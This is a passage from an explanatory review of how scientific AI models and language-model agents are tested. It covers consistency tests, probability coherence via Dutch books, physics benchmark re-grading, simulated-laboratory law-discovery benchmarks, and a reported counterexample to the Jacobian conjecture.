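More data helped when it covered the missing cases. Data on strong storms from other oceans helped FourCastNet, and data from experiments that altered genes helped the linear model of cells. Nearly two more years of protein structures did not help Boltz-2 with unfamiliar complexes, perhaps because many new entries in the database resemble old ones. A laboratory with a limited budget may therefore gain more from measuring a few unusual cases than from measuring many more usual ones.

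There is less evidence on built-in physics. In Boltz-1x, built-in physics corrected impossible shapes but did not reduce the model's dependence on familiar examples. Physical calculations were more useful as a separate check, since simulations showed that ATP would not stay in the blocked pockets. Posner and colleagues treat the failures on gene activity as evidence that scientists need models built around mechanisms. But the best method in the comparison by Panagopoulos and colleagues was a random forest, which had no explicit mechanism either, but did have better information about the genes.

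In most of these tests, the usual measures of quality barely reflected the failures. AlphaFold 3's confidence often stayed high after the researchers had ruined a protein, and FourCastNet's global accuracy hardly changed when it lost the ability to forecast the worst storms. With the altered pockets, though, a chemist who inspected the predictions could have seen some of the overlapping atoms. The easiest check is a simple baseline, such as adding two measured effects for gene activity or copying an old stretch of data for chaotic systems. These baselines take almost no computing time, and a scientist can run them before deciding whether to trust a larger model's prediction about something new.

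## Consistency tests of general-purpose language models

Most stress tests need cases with known answers, such as measured protein structures. When the answer is unknown, a scientist can still ask a model the same question in two different forms, or ask several logically linked questions, and check whether the replies conflict. This kind of test suits general-purpose language models because they accept questions in almost any wording.

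### Seating puzzles

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied their compression measure to eight language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. In these puzzles, "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" are equivalent, because both mean that A is in the middle.

In each of 100 tests, the researchers gave a model two sets of statements that allowed the same arrangements. They then asked whether each of five further statements could be true. The model failed if it accepted a statement after one set and rejected it after the other.

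GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements allowed only one arrangement, but it passed 21 percent of the compression tests. The largest version of Qwen 1.5 had the best score, 53 percent. The scoring is strict, since a model fails a test if it contradicts itself on any of five further statements. If GPT-4 had contradicted itself on each statement with an independent probability of 27 percent, it would have passed 0.73⁵, or about 21 percent, of the tests. That rate of contradiction is still high for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements. Newer models have replaced all eight that were tested, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

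### An orbit and ten forces

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues gave a version of their force task to three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This test had known answers, but it resembles a consistency test because it checked whether the models would apply a familiar law to a question that didn't mention it. In each prompt, the researchers listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, gave the true strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the other 440 values. They called the values "outcomes" and did not say that they were forces.

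One known value is enough if the solver recognises the law. In the published example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵, so its squared distance from the sun is about 728.3. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 656.5. The masses haven't changed, so the force there must be

2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3/656.5 ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵

Most of the models' predictions were poor, and symbolic regression on those predictions did not recover Newton's law. But the test covered only five solar systems, and each reply had to list 450 numbers, so a model could have failed by taking shortcuts in a tedious task. The result is therefore weak evidence about what these models could do with a clearer question. These models have also been superseded.

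### One molecule, several names

Chemists can refer to aspirin by its systematic name, 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid, or by the string CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O, written in a notation called SMILES that spells out a molecule's atoms and bonds. The preprint of *Inconsistency of LLMs in Molecular Representations* (2024) reported that leading commercial models gave consistent answers less than 1 percent of the time when the same molecule was given as a SMILES string and as a systematic name. The low figure may partly reflect inaccuracy, because two wrong answers will rarely match when the answer is itself a molecule.

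In the published version, Yan, Chen and Cho (2025) report that a change to training made the models' answers more consistent but no more accurate. They conclude that consistency and accuracy are "orthogonal properties". Training a model only for consistency may therefore produce one that makes the same mistake in every notation.

Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same molecule, Different Knowledge*, examined where such inconsistency comes from. They asked seven models about 896 approved drugs, changing only the way the question identified the drug. These are the shares of correct answers for ChemDFM-v2.0, a model specialised in chemistry:

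| Question | Common name | Systematic name | SMILES |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the drug treat? | 38.8% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Does it contain a benzene ring? | 76.7% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| How many nitrogen atoms does it have? | 41.6% | 70.3% | 59.6% |

The model often failed the first question even when it could recognise the molecule. It could give the correct common names of 62 drugs from their SMILES strings. For those drugs, it correctly identified what the drug treats 40.3 percent of the time when the question used the name, but only 3.2 percent of the time when it used the string. Across the whole set, adding the name to the string recovered most of the missing answers. So did copying the model's internal activity from a question with the name into the same question with the string.

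Saadi and Wang also paired the string for one drug with the name of another. The models' answers mostly fit the named drug on the treatment question and the drug in the string on the benzene question. When asked directly whether a name and a string matched, the models rejected only 17.5 to 43.1 percent of wrong names that belonged to similar molecules.

The models in this study have at most 72 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) also finds that performance depends on notation. The models it tests include GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but these are also small. *MolReps* (2026), a set of conversion tasks covering ten notations, offers some hope that models that learn to translate between notations will also do better at other chemistry tasks.

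The failure may matter less to a chemist designing new molecules, because a new molecule has no common name or medical record to recall. The models also answered questions about structure better from the strings than from names. The risk is greater when a chemist gives a model a list of strings and expects it to notice that one represents a drug with a known side effect.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

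People tend to misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so teachers can learn a lot from a few questions. For example, a student who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make that mistake both when defining the form and when writing a haiku. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that exams written for people are valid tests of language models only if the models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. They call a model's understanding "potemkin", after the fake villages of legend, if the model correctly answers questions that people could answer only if they understood the concept, yet gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

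"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. The paper then tested whether each model could apply the concepts that model had defined correctly. When asked whether something was an example of a concept, the models were wrong about 27 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They also failed 40 percent of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40 percent of those that involved editing one.

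The researchers tested whether each model held one wrong idea of a concept or several conflicting ones by having it write an example, or a deliberate non-example, and then judge it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its own answers in about 32 percent of cases, and o3-mini's did in fewer than 2 percent. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was also only 2 percent, yet it often misapplied the concepts, failing 52 percent of the editing tasks.

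In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and later graded their own answers. For example, one model correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then disagreed with its own answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of such failures among the nine models tested, but the second-highest rate of disagreement about its own examples. A model's score on one consistency test is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another, and neither score measures coherence in general.

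### Betting against a model's probabilities

Contradictions between probabilities can be harder to notice, because no two answers need conflict. A set of stated probabilities is incoherent if no single probability distribution agrees with all of them. Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are incoherent if and only if someone can construct a Dutch book against them, which is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) turned this theorem into a test in *Dutch Books for Language Models*.

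The researchers tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and several models with openly available weights. For each of 100 pairs of a stock and a date, the models received the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and had to forecast the next day's return on the same scale. The researchers divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "between −1 and 1". The researchers asked about each event in a separate conversation.

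In one especially incoherent case, a model gave these three probabilities:

- between −1 and 0: 40.00 percent
- between 0 and 1: 38.33 percent
- between −1 and 1: 81.67 percent

The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to only 78.33 percent. Suppose a bettor can buy or sell $1 tickets at these prices. The bettor buys a ticket on each of the first two events for a total of 78.33 cents and sells a ticket on the third for 81.67 cents, which leaves 3.34 cents in hand. The result of the bets doesn't change this:

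| Return | Tickets bought pay | Ticket sold costs | Final profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | $1 | $1 | 3.34 cents |
| Between 0 and 1 | $1 | $1 | 3.34 cents |
| Anything else | $0 | $0 | 3.34 cents |

The three tickets have a total face value of $3, so the guaranteed profit is about 1.11 cents per dollar staked, or 0.0111.

With 14 probabilities, a computer has to search for the best combination of bets. Let *pᵢ* be the probability the model gives to event *i*, and *bᵢ* the stake on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. For each of the four ranges, the bettor's profit if the return falls there is the sum of

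*bᵢ* × (1 − *pᵢ*) for each event that happens, and *bᵢ* × (0 − *pᵢ*) for each event that doesn't

The computer finds the stakes that maximize the smallest of these four profits, with the total size of the stakes capped at 1. This is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly, so the method finds the largest guaranteed profit instead of checking only a few rules, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

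The profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. The whole set can be made coherent by changing each probability by no more than this amount, and no smaller limit would be enough. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 1.11 percentage points each and lowering the third by the same amount gives 41.11, 39.44 and 80.56 percent, which are coherent apart from rounding.

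### How large the profits were, and what increased them

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most coherent, with an average profit of 0.0021. The profit was at least 0.01 for only six of its 100 stock-days. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 0.1994. An error of 20 percentage points could easily reverse a scientist's decision, while one of 0.2 points would rarely matter.

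The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, which average the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. But the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is compatible with Yan and colleagues' result, because the same improvements could make a model both more coherent and more accurate, even if training for consistency alone doesn't improve accuracy. Some of the models may also have learned the actual returns in training, because their data extended beyond the test dates.

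Andrews and Sarkar used only GPT-OSS-120B to study what increased the profit. Questions that linked two stocks or two days increased it, even when the number of questions stayed the same. Adding a news headline also increased it, as did telling the model to start from how often past returns fell in each range. Giving the model those frequencies reduced it. Irrelevant remarks could increase the profit roughly tenfold. The largest increases came from a note that the person's "gut says the probability is around 70%" and one that the person felt optimistic, but a mention of having had coffee that morning also increased it.

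Random variation explains little of this, because 95 percent of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. However, asking about all 14 events in one prompt reduced the profit almost to zero. The model could produce a coherent set of forecasts when given all the questions together, but not when given them one at a time.

The method also works for events that haven't happened. When the researchers asked about a day's stock return two, five or ten years in the future, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008. A climate scientist could apply the same test to forecasts for 2080. Stock returns are unusually hard to predict, though, so the profits may be very different in other fields.

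### Physics answers wrongly marked wrong

Newer models do much better on physics problems than these failures might suggest. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 250 answers by GPT-5.6-Sol that automatic graders had marked wrong on four benchmarks. The model had made a true physics error in only 12. In 143 cases the question or its official answer was faulty, and in the other 95 the model's answer was correct. For example, one grader rejected a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the official answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same value.

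The team also examined two other benchmarks and fixed many of their questions. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on one of them, CritPt, rose from 32 percent to 87.5 percent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the team reviewed only 56 of the 70 problems, kept 54 and worked out its own reference answers.

The count of 12 errors may leave out some of the model's mistakes. On two of the four benchmarks, the review included only questions that the model had failed five times in a row. When a question was faulty, reviewers recorded that fault whether or not the model had also made a mistake.

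The corrected scores are also evidence of inconsistency. On the 116 sound physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written problems, GPT-5.6-Sol solved 91.4 percent at least once in four attempts, but only 78.7 percent of all its attempts were correct. It therefore solved 106 questions at least once and failed 59 of its attempts at them. Each of these questions had at most three failed attempts, so the model gave both accepted and rejected answers to at least 20 questions.

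The study is strong evidence that leading models can do advanced physics, but it doesn't answer the argument by Mancoridis and colleagues that a model can pass an exam without the understanding a person would need. A physicist might find some of the remaining errors odd. In one problem, the model correctly found three factors, 48, 16 and 128, but in all four attempts it added their reciprocals, although the question asked for the sum of the factors.

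Faulty questions can also distort the results of consistency tests. One CritPt problem didn't specify which of two common conventions to use for the spin of a particle, and the energies they give differ by a factor of four. A model that used one convention in one run and the other in the next would appear to contradict itself, although both answers could be right.

### Whether human experts would pass

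None of these studies gave people the same tests under the same conditions. Mancoridis and colleagues show examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure this. Andrews and Sarkar note that researchers have often found incoherent probabilities in people too. In the physics study, two reviewers examined 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed in 56 of those about whether the fault lay with the model, the grader or the question. The reviewers were physics doctoral students working in areas they had chosen as their own.

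The tests also disadvantage models by asking each question in a new conversation. A model therefore cannot remember its earlier answers and adjust later ones to match, as a forecaster answering 14 questions in a row can. It would be fairer to compare the model with 14 equally skilled forecasters who each answer one question, and they would probably disagree by more than 0.2 percentage points.

But some of the failures look unlike human ones. Many chemists couldn't say what a drug treats from its SMILES string because they wouldn't recognise the molecule, but a chemist who had just identified the string as aspirin would be unlikely to forget what aspirin is for. This difference makes a model's mistakes harder for a colleague to anticipate, even if the model makes fewer of them.

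### When a model can run code

Many of these contradictions disappear if the model can calculate. A short program can list all six seating arrangements and remove those that a statement rules out. Another can fit an inverse-square law to ten forces, once the model proposes it. Existing chemistry software can count the rings and atoms in a SMILES string. A database lookup can supply the drug's common name, and in Saadi and Wang's tests, supplying that name was enough to restore most of the lost answers.

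Probabilities are just as easy to make consistent. If a model first gives each of the four ranges a probability, and these sum to 1, a program can compute all 14 answers by adding them, and no Dutch book is possible. The four starting probabilities might still be bad, and an irrelevant remark could still change them, but every answer would reflect the same error, without the contradiction that could have alerted a user.

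Code helps less when the model sets up the calculation incorrectly. GPT-5.6-Sol had tools for the corrected questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but its answers still varied between attempts. In one problem about an exploding projectile, it applied a centre-of-mass rule to the fragments' landing points. The fragments could land at different times, so the rule did not necessarily hold, and running the calculation in code would not have fixed that.

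Scientists often have to make such choices without a well-defined question to guide them. John Sous, one of the physicists behind the re-grading, told The News International (*Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, 2026) that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but that interesting physics begins when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it. Ansari and colleagues also tried teams of agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, but the agents did not fully solve any of them. A researcher can still use a consistency test at this stage by giving the same confusing data to several fresh copies of a language model and comparing their assumptions. If the assumptions differ, the researcher knows which ones to test first.

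## Trials in simulated laboratories

The experiments so far looked for a world model inside a network or inferred one from its answers. A language model working as an agent can also write a world model down, as equations or a short program. People can read the program, run it in new situations and compare the results with what happens. Such a program is coherent almost automatically, but its equations may still be wrong. Researchers test how often agents get the equations right by building simulated systems with hidden rules and letting agents experiment on them.

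### Altered laws and strange worlds

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) used 108 altered versions of 12 well-known laws of physics, so that an agent could not answer from memory. For example, a quantity that depended on the square of another might depend on its cube instead. Each altered law appeared alone and inside two larger systems, which made 324 tasks. The agent received a list of the variables, chose values for them, saw the results and submitted a formula. The formula counted as correct if it had the right form, whatever the values of its constants.

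GPT-5 found the law in 75.9 percent of the tasks, but in only 40.3 percent of those that combined the hardest laws with the most complex systems. Even a little noise in the measurements sharply reduced accuracy. Access to a code interpreter made some of the stronger models perform worse, because they settled on a formula too early and kept adjusting it. These models date from 2025, so the scores are out of date.

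A program can predict well without the right formula. Mandve and Fernando (2026), in *Explore, Then Commit*, gave GPT-4.1 a better procedure for choosing measurements and analysing them on the same kind of task. On medium-difficulty laws, with a code interpreter, the average prediction error fell from 0.626 to 0.149, but the share of correct formulas rose only from 37.5 to 43.1 percent. They also found that the usual error score could hide missing predictions. One program for the bending of light produced a prediction at only 770 of 4,259 test points, yet received an ordinary score because the scoring skipped the others.

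*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) required agents to predict and explain how particles move in 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as invisible particles, extra dimensions or forces that change over time. The agent placed particles, watched them move, and submitted a program and an explanation in words. A separate language model graded the explanation using a guide written by experts.

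Claude Opus 4.7 passed half the worlds at least once in five attempts, and GPT-5.5 passed 36 percent. GPT-5.5's predictions were more accurate, with a typical error of 0.002 against Claude's 0.01. Their explanations were about equally good overall, but Claude's kept improving with more rounds of experiments, while GPT-5.5's stopped improving after four rounds even as its predictions got better. Both models had the most trouble with worlds that contained something hidden, such as an invisible kind of particle.

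### Building a model without a starting formula

*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested whether agents could construct an ansatz, the trial form of an equation, themselves. A computer generated 80 random programs in a small modelling language, each defining a system from one of 20 areas, including chemical reactions, ecosystems, networks and waves. Agents wrote their models in the same language, so they could always express the right answer. They knew which quantities they could measure and control, but not how many hidden variables there were, how anything interacted, or which measurements were useless.

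In one of the ecosystems, the agent could measure two populations, *x* and *y*, and set the rate *u* at which a feed replenished their resources. The true program contained two hidden resources. Population *x* grew on a resource that only *y* depleted, and *y* grew on a resource that only *x* depleted. The agent had 243 units to spend on experiments, and GPT-6 Astra spent them as follows:

| Experiment | Price | Number bought | Total |
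|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Run with chosen starting populations | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Sudden change to one population | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| One population held fixed for a time | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Run at a chosen feed rate | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Run with more extreme starting populations or a longer duration | 14 | 4 | 56 |
| Exact reading of one hidden variable | 15 | 7 | 105 |

It spent more than two-fifths of its budget on reading hidden variables, which established that there were exactly two. It then compared models with one and two resources as the data came in. For each model it proposed, a fitting program searched for the coefficients that best reproduced all the purchased runs, and returned them with the remaining error. After 32 such fits, GPT-6 Astra submitted this model, in which *r* and *s* are the hidden resources and a prime means "rate of change":

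*x*′ = 0.356*x*/(0.947 + *x*) + *x*(*r* − 1.239)

*y*′ = *y*(*s* − 0.372 − 0.141*y*²)

*r*′ = 0.080*u* − (0.130 + 0.012*x* + 0.009*y*)*r*

*s*′ = 0.028*u* − (0.199 + 0.012*x* + 0.009*y*)*s*

In the first two equations, each population grows faster when its resource is plentiful. In the last two, the feed adds to both resources, some of each is lost naturally, and both populations use up both resources.

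Ji and colleagues then compared the model's predictions with 17 hidden experiments. Eight had unusual starting populations or feed rates, six had interventions or altered conditions, and three lasted ten times as long as a standard run. For each kind of test, they calculated a score by dividing the typical error by the spread of the true values, defined as their standard deviation plus 5 percent of their average size. A model passed if its worst score across the three kinds of test was below 0.1. GPT-6 Astra passed with a worst score of 0.091, although it was wrong about which population depletes which resource.

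### How many systems the agents solved

The nine language models solved between 21 and 60 percent of the 80 systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 48, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38 and the others solved between 17 and 24. Ji and colleagues also tried classical and neural methods, including symbolic regression, on the 64 systems whose behaviour involves no chance:

| Kind of system | Systems | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Classical and neural methods together |
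|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing over time | 36 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Changing over time and space | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Static or causal relations | 16 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| All 64 without chance | 64 | 39 | 31 | 14 |
| Random processes | 16 | 9 | 7 | not tested |

The comparison favored the older methods in one respect, because a system counted as solved if any of them succeeded on any of up to three datasets, one of which came from the experiments GPT-6 Astra had run. The language models did better only on systems that change over time. On tasks closer to curve fitting, the older methods combined did slightly better.

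The agents didn't succeed by recalling textbook laws. In 449 of 717 investigations, an agent tried at least one model that matched a named law, but usually switched to a different model. Of the 34 final models that matched a nonlinear named law, only two passed, compared with 228 of the other 658. General scientific knowledge could still have helped the agents decide what to try, such as a hidden food supply in an ecosystem.

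The main results come from one attempt per system and were partly affected by luck. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude repeated 20 of the systems, they got the same result as the first time in 78 percent of cases. The agents also couldn't write and run their own analysis code, which many research agents can do, so the scores may understate what these models could achieve in practice. Ji and colleagues did not test human scientists, so it is unknown how hard an expert would find the systems.

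### Why agents failed

An agent can fail because it chose the wrong experiments or drew the wrong conclusions from them. To separate these causes, Ji and colleagues fitted the true equations to the data from each of the 490 failed investigations, leaving only the coefficients to be found. The fitted equations passed the hidden tests in 268 cases. In another 180, they passed only if the fitting program started from the true coefficients. In the remaining 42, the program could not fit even the true equations well enough to pass.

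They also swapped equations and data between agents. For systems that GPT-6 Astra had solved, its equations passed in 193 of 210 cases when refitted to a failing agent's data. The failing agents' equations passed in only 11 of 197 cases when refitted to GPT-6 Astra's data. The choice of equations therefore mattered much more than the choice of experiments.

But data that are good enough to fit the right equations may still not identify them. Of the 321 failed models that ran properly on the deterministic systems, 163 closely reproduced the agent's own data, so those agents had little sign that anything was wrong. They needed another experiment for which their model and a better one would predict different results.

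Hidden variables explain only part of the difficulty. Four agents investigated 18 systems again with all the hidden variables recorded, and 55 of their 72 investigations still failed, compared with 64 when the variables were hidden. The same agents failed only 25 percent of the time on other systems that had no hidden variables, so the 18 systems must have been harder in other ways.

Even when an agent knew which variables affected one another, finding how they did so could be difficult. In a network of 12 nodes, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash both found all 16 connections. DeepSeek's model made the influence of one node on another proportional to the difference between them. In GPT-6 Astra's model, as in the real system, the influence levelled off according to the function tanh. The two rules give similar results for small differences (tanh(0.4) is 0.38), but the hidden tests could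 begin with differences as large as 2.4, for which tanh gives only 0.98. DeepSeek's final error was about ten times GPT-6 Astra's.

Agents also tended to choose revisions that fitted the data they already had. DeepSeek's first model of another of the ecosystems was far from perfect, with a test error of 0.29. Its final model fitted the same eight runs much better, reducing the error on them by 76 percent, but its test error rose to 126. At the lowest feed rate, the new equation for one population, *b*, was

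*b*′ = −0.427*b* + 0.441*b*²

This gives a slow decline for a population of 0.5, but growth without limit for a population above about 0.97. DeepSeek's runs at that feed rate never reached this threshold, but a hidden test at another feed rate started well above the threshold for that rate. The first model had avoided such an explosion because it included a term that restrained large populations.

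In 235 of the 510 investigations with more than one submission, the final model predicted worse than an earlier one. Ji and colleagues could compare the two models on identical data in 48 of these cases, and in 35 of them the model that predicted worse fitted the data better. Choosing the worse model rarely changed the overall result, since agents replaced a passing model with a failing one in only seven investigations. Agents could not easily set data aside for testing because the fitting program used all the data they had bought, but they could still have bought a run under extreme conditions to see which model still predicted well.

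### Reusing a mechanism

If an agent has learned how one system works, that knowledge should help with related systems. Ji and colleagues tested this by placing the same mechanism in two systems with different variables and equations. After an agent had investigated one system, fresh copies of the agent investigated the other, with or without a program from the first investigation.

Copies that had a correct program solved the related system in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for copies without one. A correct program gave no clear advantage on a control system that lacked the mechanism (2 of 42 attempts, compared with 1 of 64). The benefit therefore seems to come from the mechanism and not simply from having an example of a working program.

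The difference between 15 of 42 and 5 of 64 may exaggerate the benefit, because agents that found a correct program themselves may have been better at these problems anyway. It is fairer to compare agents given the true program, which solved 10 of 36 related systems, with agents that started from nothing, which solved 4 of 35. This still suggests that knowing the mechanism helps, but the uncertainty is large and there were only four sets of systems. Most agents failed even when given the right program for the first system, so it is also hard to recognise where a mechanism applies and to build the rest of a model around it.

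### Different models that pass the same tests

GPT-6 Astra's model of the ecosystem was not unusual in passing with the wrong equations. Ji and colleagues compared all 230 passing models with the true programs, ignoring the names of variables and the values of coefficients:

| Compared with the true program | Passing models |
|---|---|
| Same terms | 6 |
| Same variables affecting one another, but different terms | 171 |
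| Same number of hidden variables, but different connections | 28 |
| Different number of hidden variables | 25 |

Of the 230, 224 differed from the truth in their terms, and 25 had the wrong number of hidden variables. Many of the differences are between functions with similar shapes, such as two ways of making an effect level off.

A model can also pass by being only approximately right. If the limit on the error had been 0.02 instead of 0.1, only 115 models would have passed. But a strict limit can also reject the true equations, because noise in the data affects the fitted coefficients. For the ecosystem described above, the true equations had an error of up to 0.057 after fitting, not far below GPT-6 Astra's 0.091.

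A model with small prediction errors can still give a mistaken explanation. In GPT-6 Astra's model, *x* consumes *r*, the resource it grows on. When both populations are at 1, they account for only about 14 percent of the loss of *r*, and natural losses account for the rest. An ecologist could use the model to forecast the populations, but would be wrong about whether *x* depletes *r*.

An experiment with an exact reading of the resource *r* could expose this mistake. Suppose *y* stays at 1 while the experimenter raises *x* from 1 to 2.5 and holds it there. According to the model, *r* would eventually settle about 11 percent lower. In the true system, *r* would not change, because *x* doesn't consume it.

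Sometimes no such experiment is possible. *Laws of Physics* (2023) discusses rival laws that fit all the evidence anyone will ever obtain, for example because they disagree only about a region of space and time that nobody observes. If there is one true law, at most one of the rivals is true, and the problem is what could justify believing that one over the others.

It is therefore too strict to require a world model to have the same equations and hidden variables as the real system. The connections matter more. Of the final models with the right connections, 47 percent passed, compared with 17 percent of the others. A scientist planning an intervention needs a model that is right about what the intervention will affect, but may not need the exact formula for how an influence levels off. Getting the connections right is still a more demanding standard than forecasting accurately, as the mistake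 about *x* and its food shows.

It also affects how researchers should score agents. NewtonBench would reject a model with the wrong formula even if it predicted every experiment well. Unsatz accepts such a model, as does *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which scores agents' models by how well they forecast the results of new interventions. Neither approach directly checks whether a person could learn the right explanation from the model.

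### Problems chosen by scientists

In *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well agents could explain the phenomena in real research problems. They and ten scientists chose 26 partly solved problems in six fields, including how a worm's nervous system guides its movement and how Antarctic ice shelves deform. The agents mostly experimented on scientific simulators, although some of the test data came from the original studies. The agents had up to four hours per problem and could not look up the research behind it.

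The scientists wrote 306 questions about what a good explanation should reveal, such as why ice deforms differently when it is squeezed and when it is stretched. Two language models then judged whether each agent's proposed mechanism answered them. The human scores are for the explanations that scientists had already developed:

| | Predictive accuracy | Questions about insight | Problems on which the mechanism broke a basic scientific constraint |
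|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The agents almost matched the scientists on prediction but were far behind on insight. The design explains part of this gap. Many of the questions were based on what human researchers had already found, so an agent could get no credit for finding something new and important. The scientists also had much longer than four hours. When Geng and colleagues gave Claude the questions in advance on two problems, its insight score rose substantially, so it could produce more of the desired explanations when it knew what to look for.

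The agents' failures to respect basic constraints are harder to excuse. So is the tendency experts saw in them to treat a good fit as an explanation. In one study of how worms search for food, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between nerve cells until a simulation matched the target behaviour, then presented this as the mechanism. The match could show that adjusting the connections can produce the behaviour, but other changes might produce it too.

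The judges could run new experiments with an agent's mechanism before deciding what it explained. When they had no access to the simulator, they gave Claude 22.7 percent for insight instead of 42.4 percent. So some of the insight came from the judges' work with the mechanism and was missing from Claude's own account. An advantage of writing a model down is that other researchers can learn things from it that its author missed. But this also makes the scores depend on the judges, and the experts thought some of the judges' assessments were too generous. One fusion scientist compared Claude's best work on a reactor problem to that of a master's student.

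### What simulated laboratories leave out

In all these tests, people had already chosen the question. The agents in Unsatz knew what they could measure, what they could change and how their models would be scored. Even in EurekaBench, scientists picked the puzzling observation that started each investigation. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) gives models more freedom by letting them explore simulated rooms. In 14 of the 15 basic rooms, one law of physics is different. The other room has ordinary physics, so a model that always reports something strange will be wrong there. But a person still designed each room to contain one surprise or none.

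Unlike scientists, the agents in Unsatz also had a guarantee that the true equations would fit within the modelling language, need no more than 16 coefficients, and be discoverable with the available budget if the agent had the right idea. The language is fairly broad. Ji and colleagues could express 362 of 368 well-known models in it within the limits. One exception is the Hodgkin–Huxley model of nerve impulses, which needs 26 coefficients. Others contain kinds of spatial change that the language cannot describe. An agent facing such a system would have to realise that its language was inadequate and extend it, which the test gave it no way to do.

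Simulated instruments are also more dependable than real ones. Unsatz includes noisy and distorted sensors, and some that measure nothing useful. Agents often failed to ignore the useless sensors. In systems that had them, 115 of 127 final models included predictions of at least one useless measurement. But the noise follows a fixed pattern, and each run is a fresh simulation of the same system. In a real laboratory, a sensor may slowly drift, or a batch of cells may be contaminated. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their particle worlds contain no instrument errors beyond a little random noise.

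In a real laboratory, a result that contradicts a model may therefore be a reason to doubt the measurement. Yang and colleagues, who are building systems for open-ended research, list a faulty procedure, a hidden influence and a bad simulator among the other possible causes. They also count it as progress if an agent shows that an effect does not repeat or that the available measurements cannot answer a question. Unsatz does not allow for such a result, because every system in it has an answer. The reactor problem in EurekaBench came closer to this situation. Claude noticed that one of its findings might be an artefact of a minimum value built into the simulation, but did not lower that value to check.

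## The record of discoveries made with language models

Every system in the simulated laboratories had an answer built in before an agent looked for it. For real open problems, where nobody knows the answer in advance, the evidence consists of individual cases in which people and a model worked on a problem and then checked the result by means outside the model. One check took a few minutes of algebra, while another requires laboratory work that is still unfinished.

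### A counterexample on three lines

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point. If the Jacobian isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point, because no two points close to it land on the same spot. The Jacobian conjecture held that if the Jacobian is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two points land on the same spot, however far apart they are.

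In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the conjecture is false. Monash Lens used the wording of the post as a headline, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The mathematician Terence Tao gives the map in full on the blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Writing *p* for 1 + *xy*, it takes (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three numbers:

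*p*³*z* + *y*²*p*(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*xp*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The Jacobian is −2 everywhere, which anyone can confirm with routine algebra. Yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all land on (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second of them, *xy* is −3/2 and *p* is −1/2, so the three numbers are

−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

−1.5 + 4.875 − 3.375 = 0

2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0

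One such map is enough to refute the conjecture in three dimensions, and therefore in all higher ones. The two-dimensional case is still open.

The map was much harder to find than to check. The Jacobian of three polynomials of degree seven can have terms up to degree 18, and making all the non-constant terms vanish means satisfying about 1,300 equations with only 360 coefficients. Tao therefore thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map.

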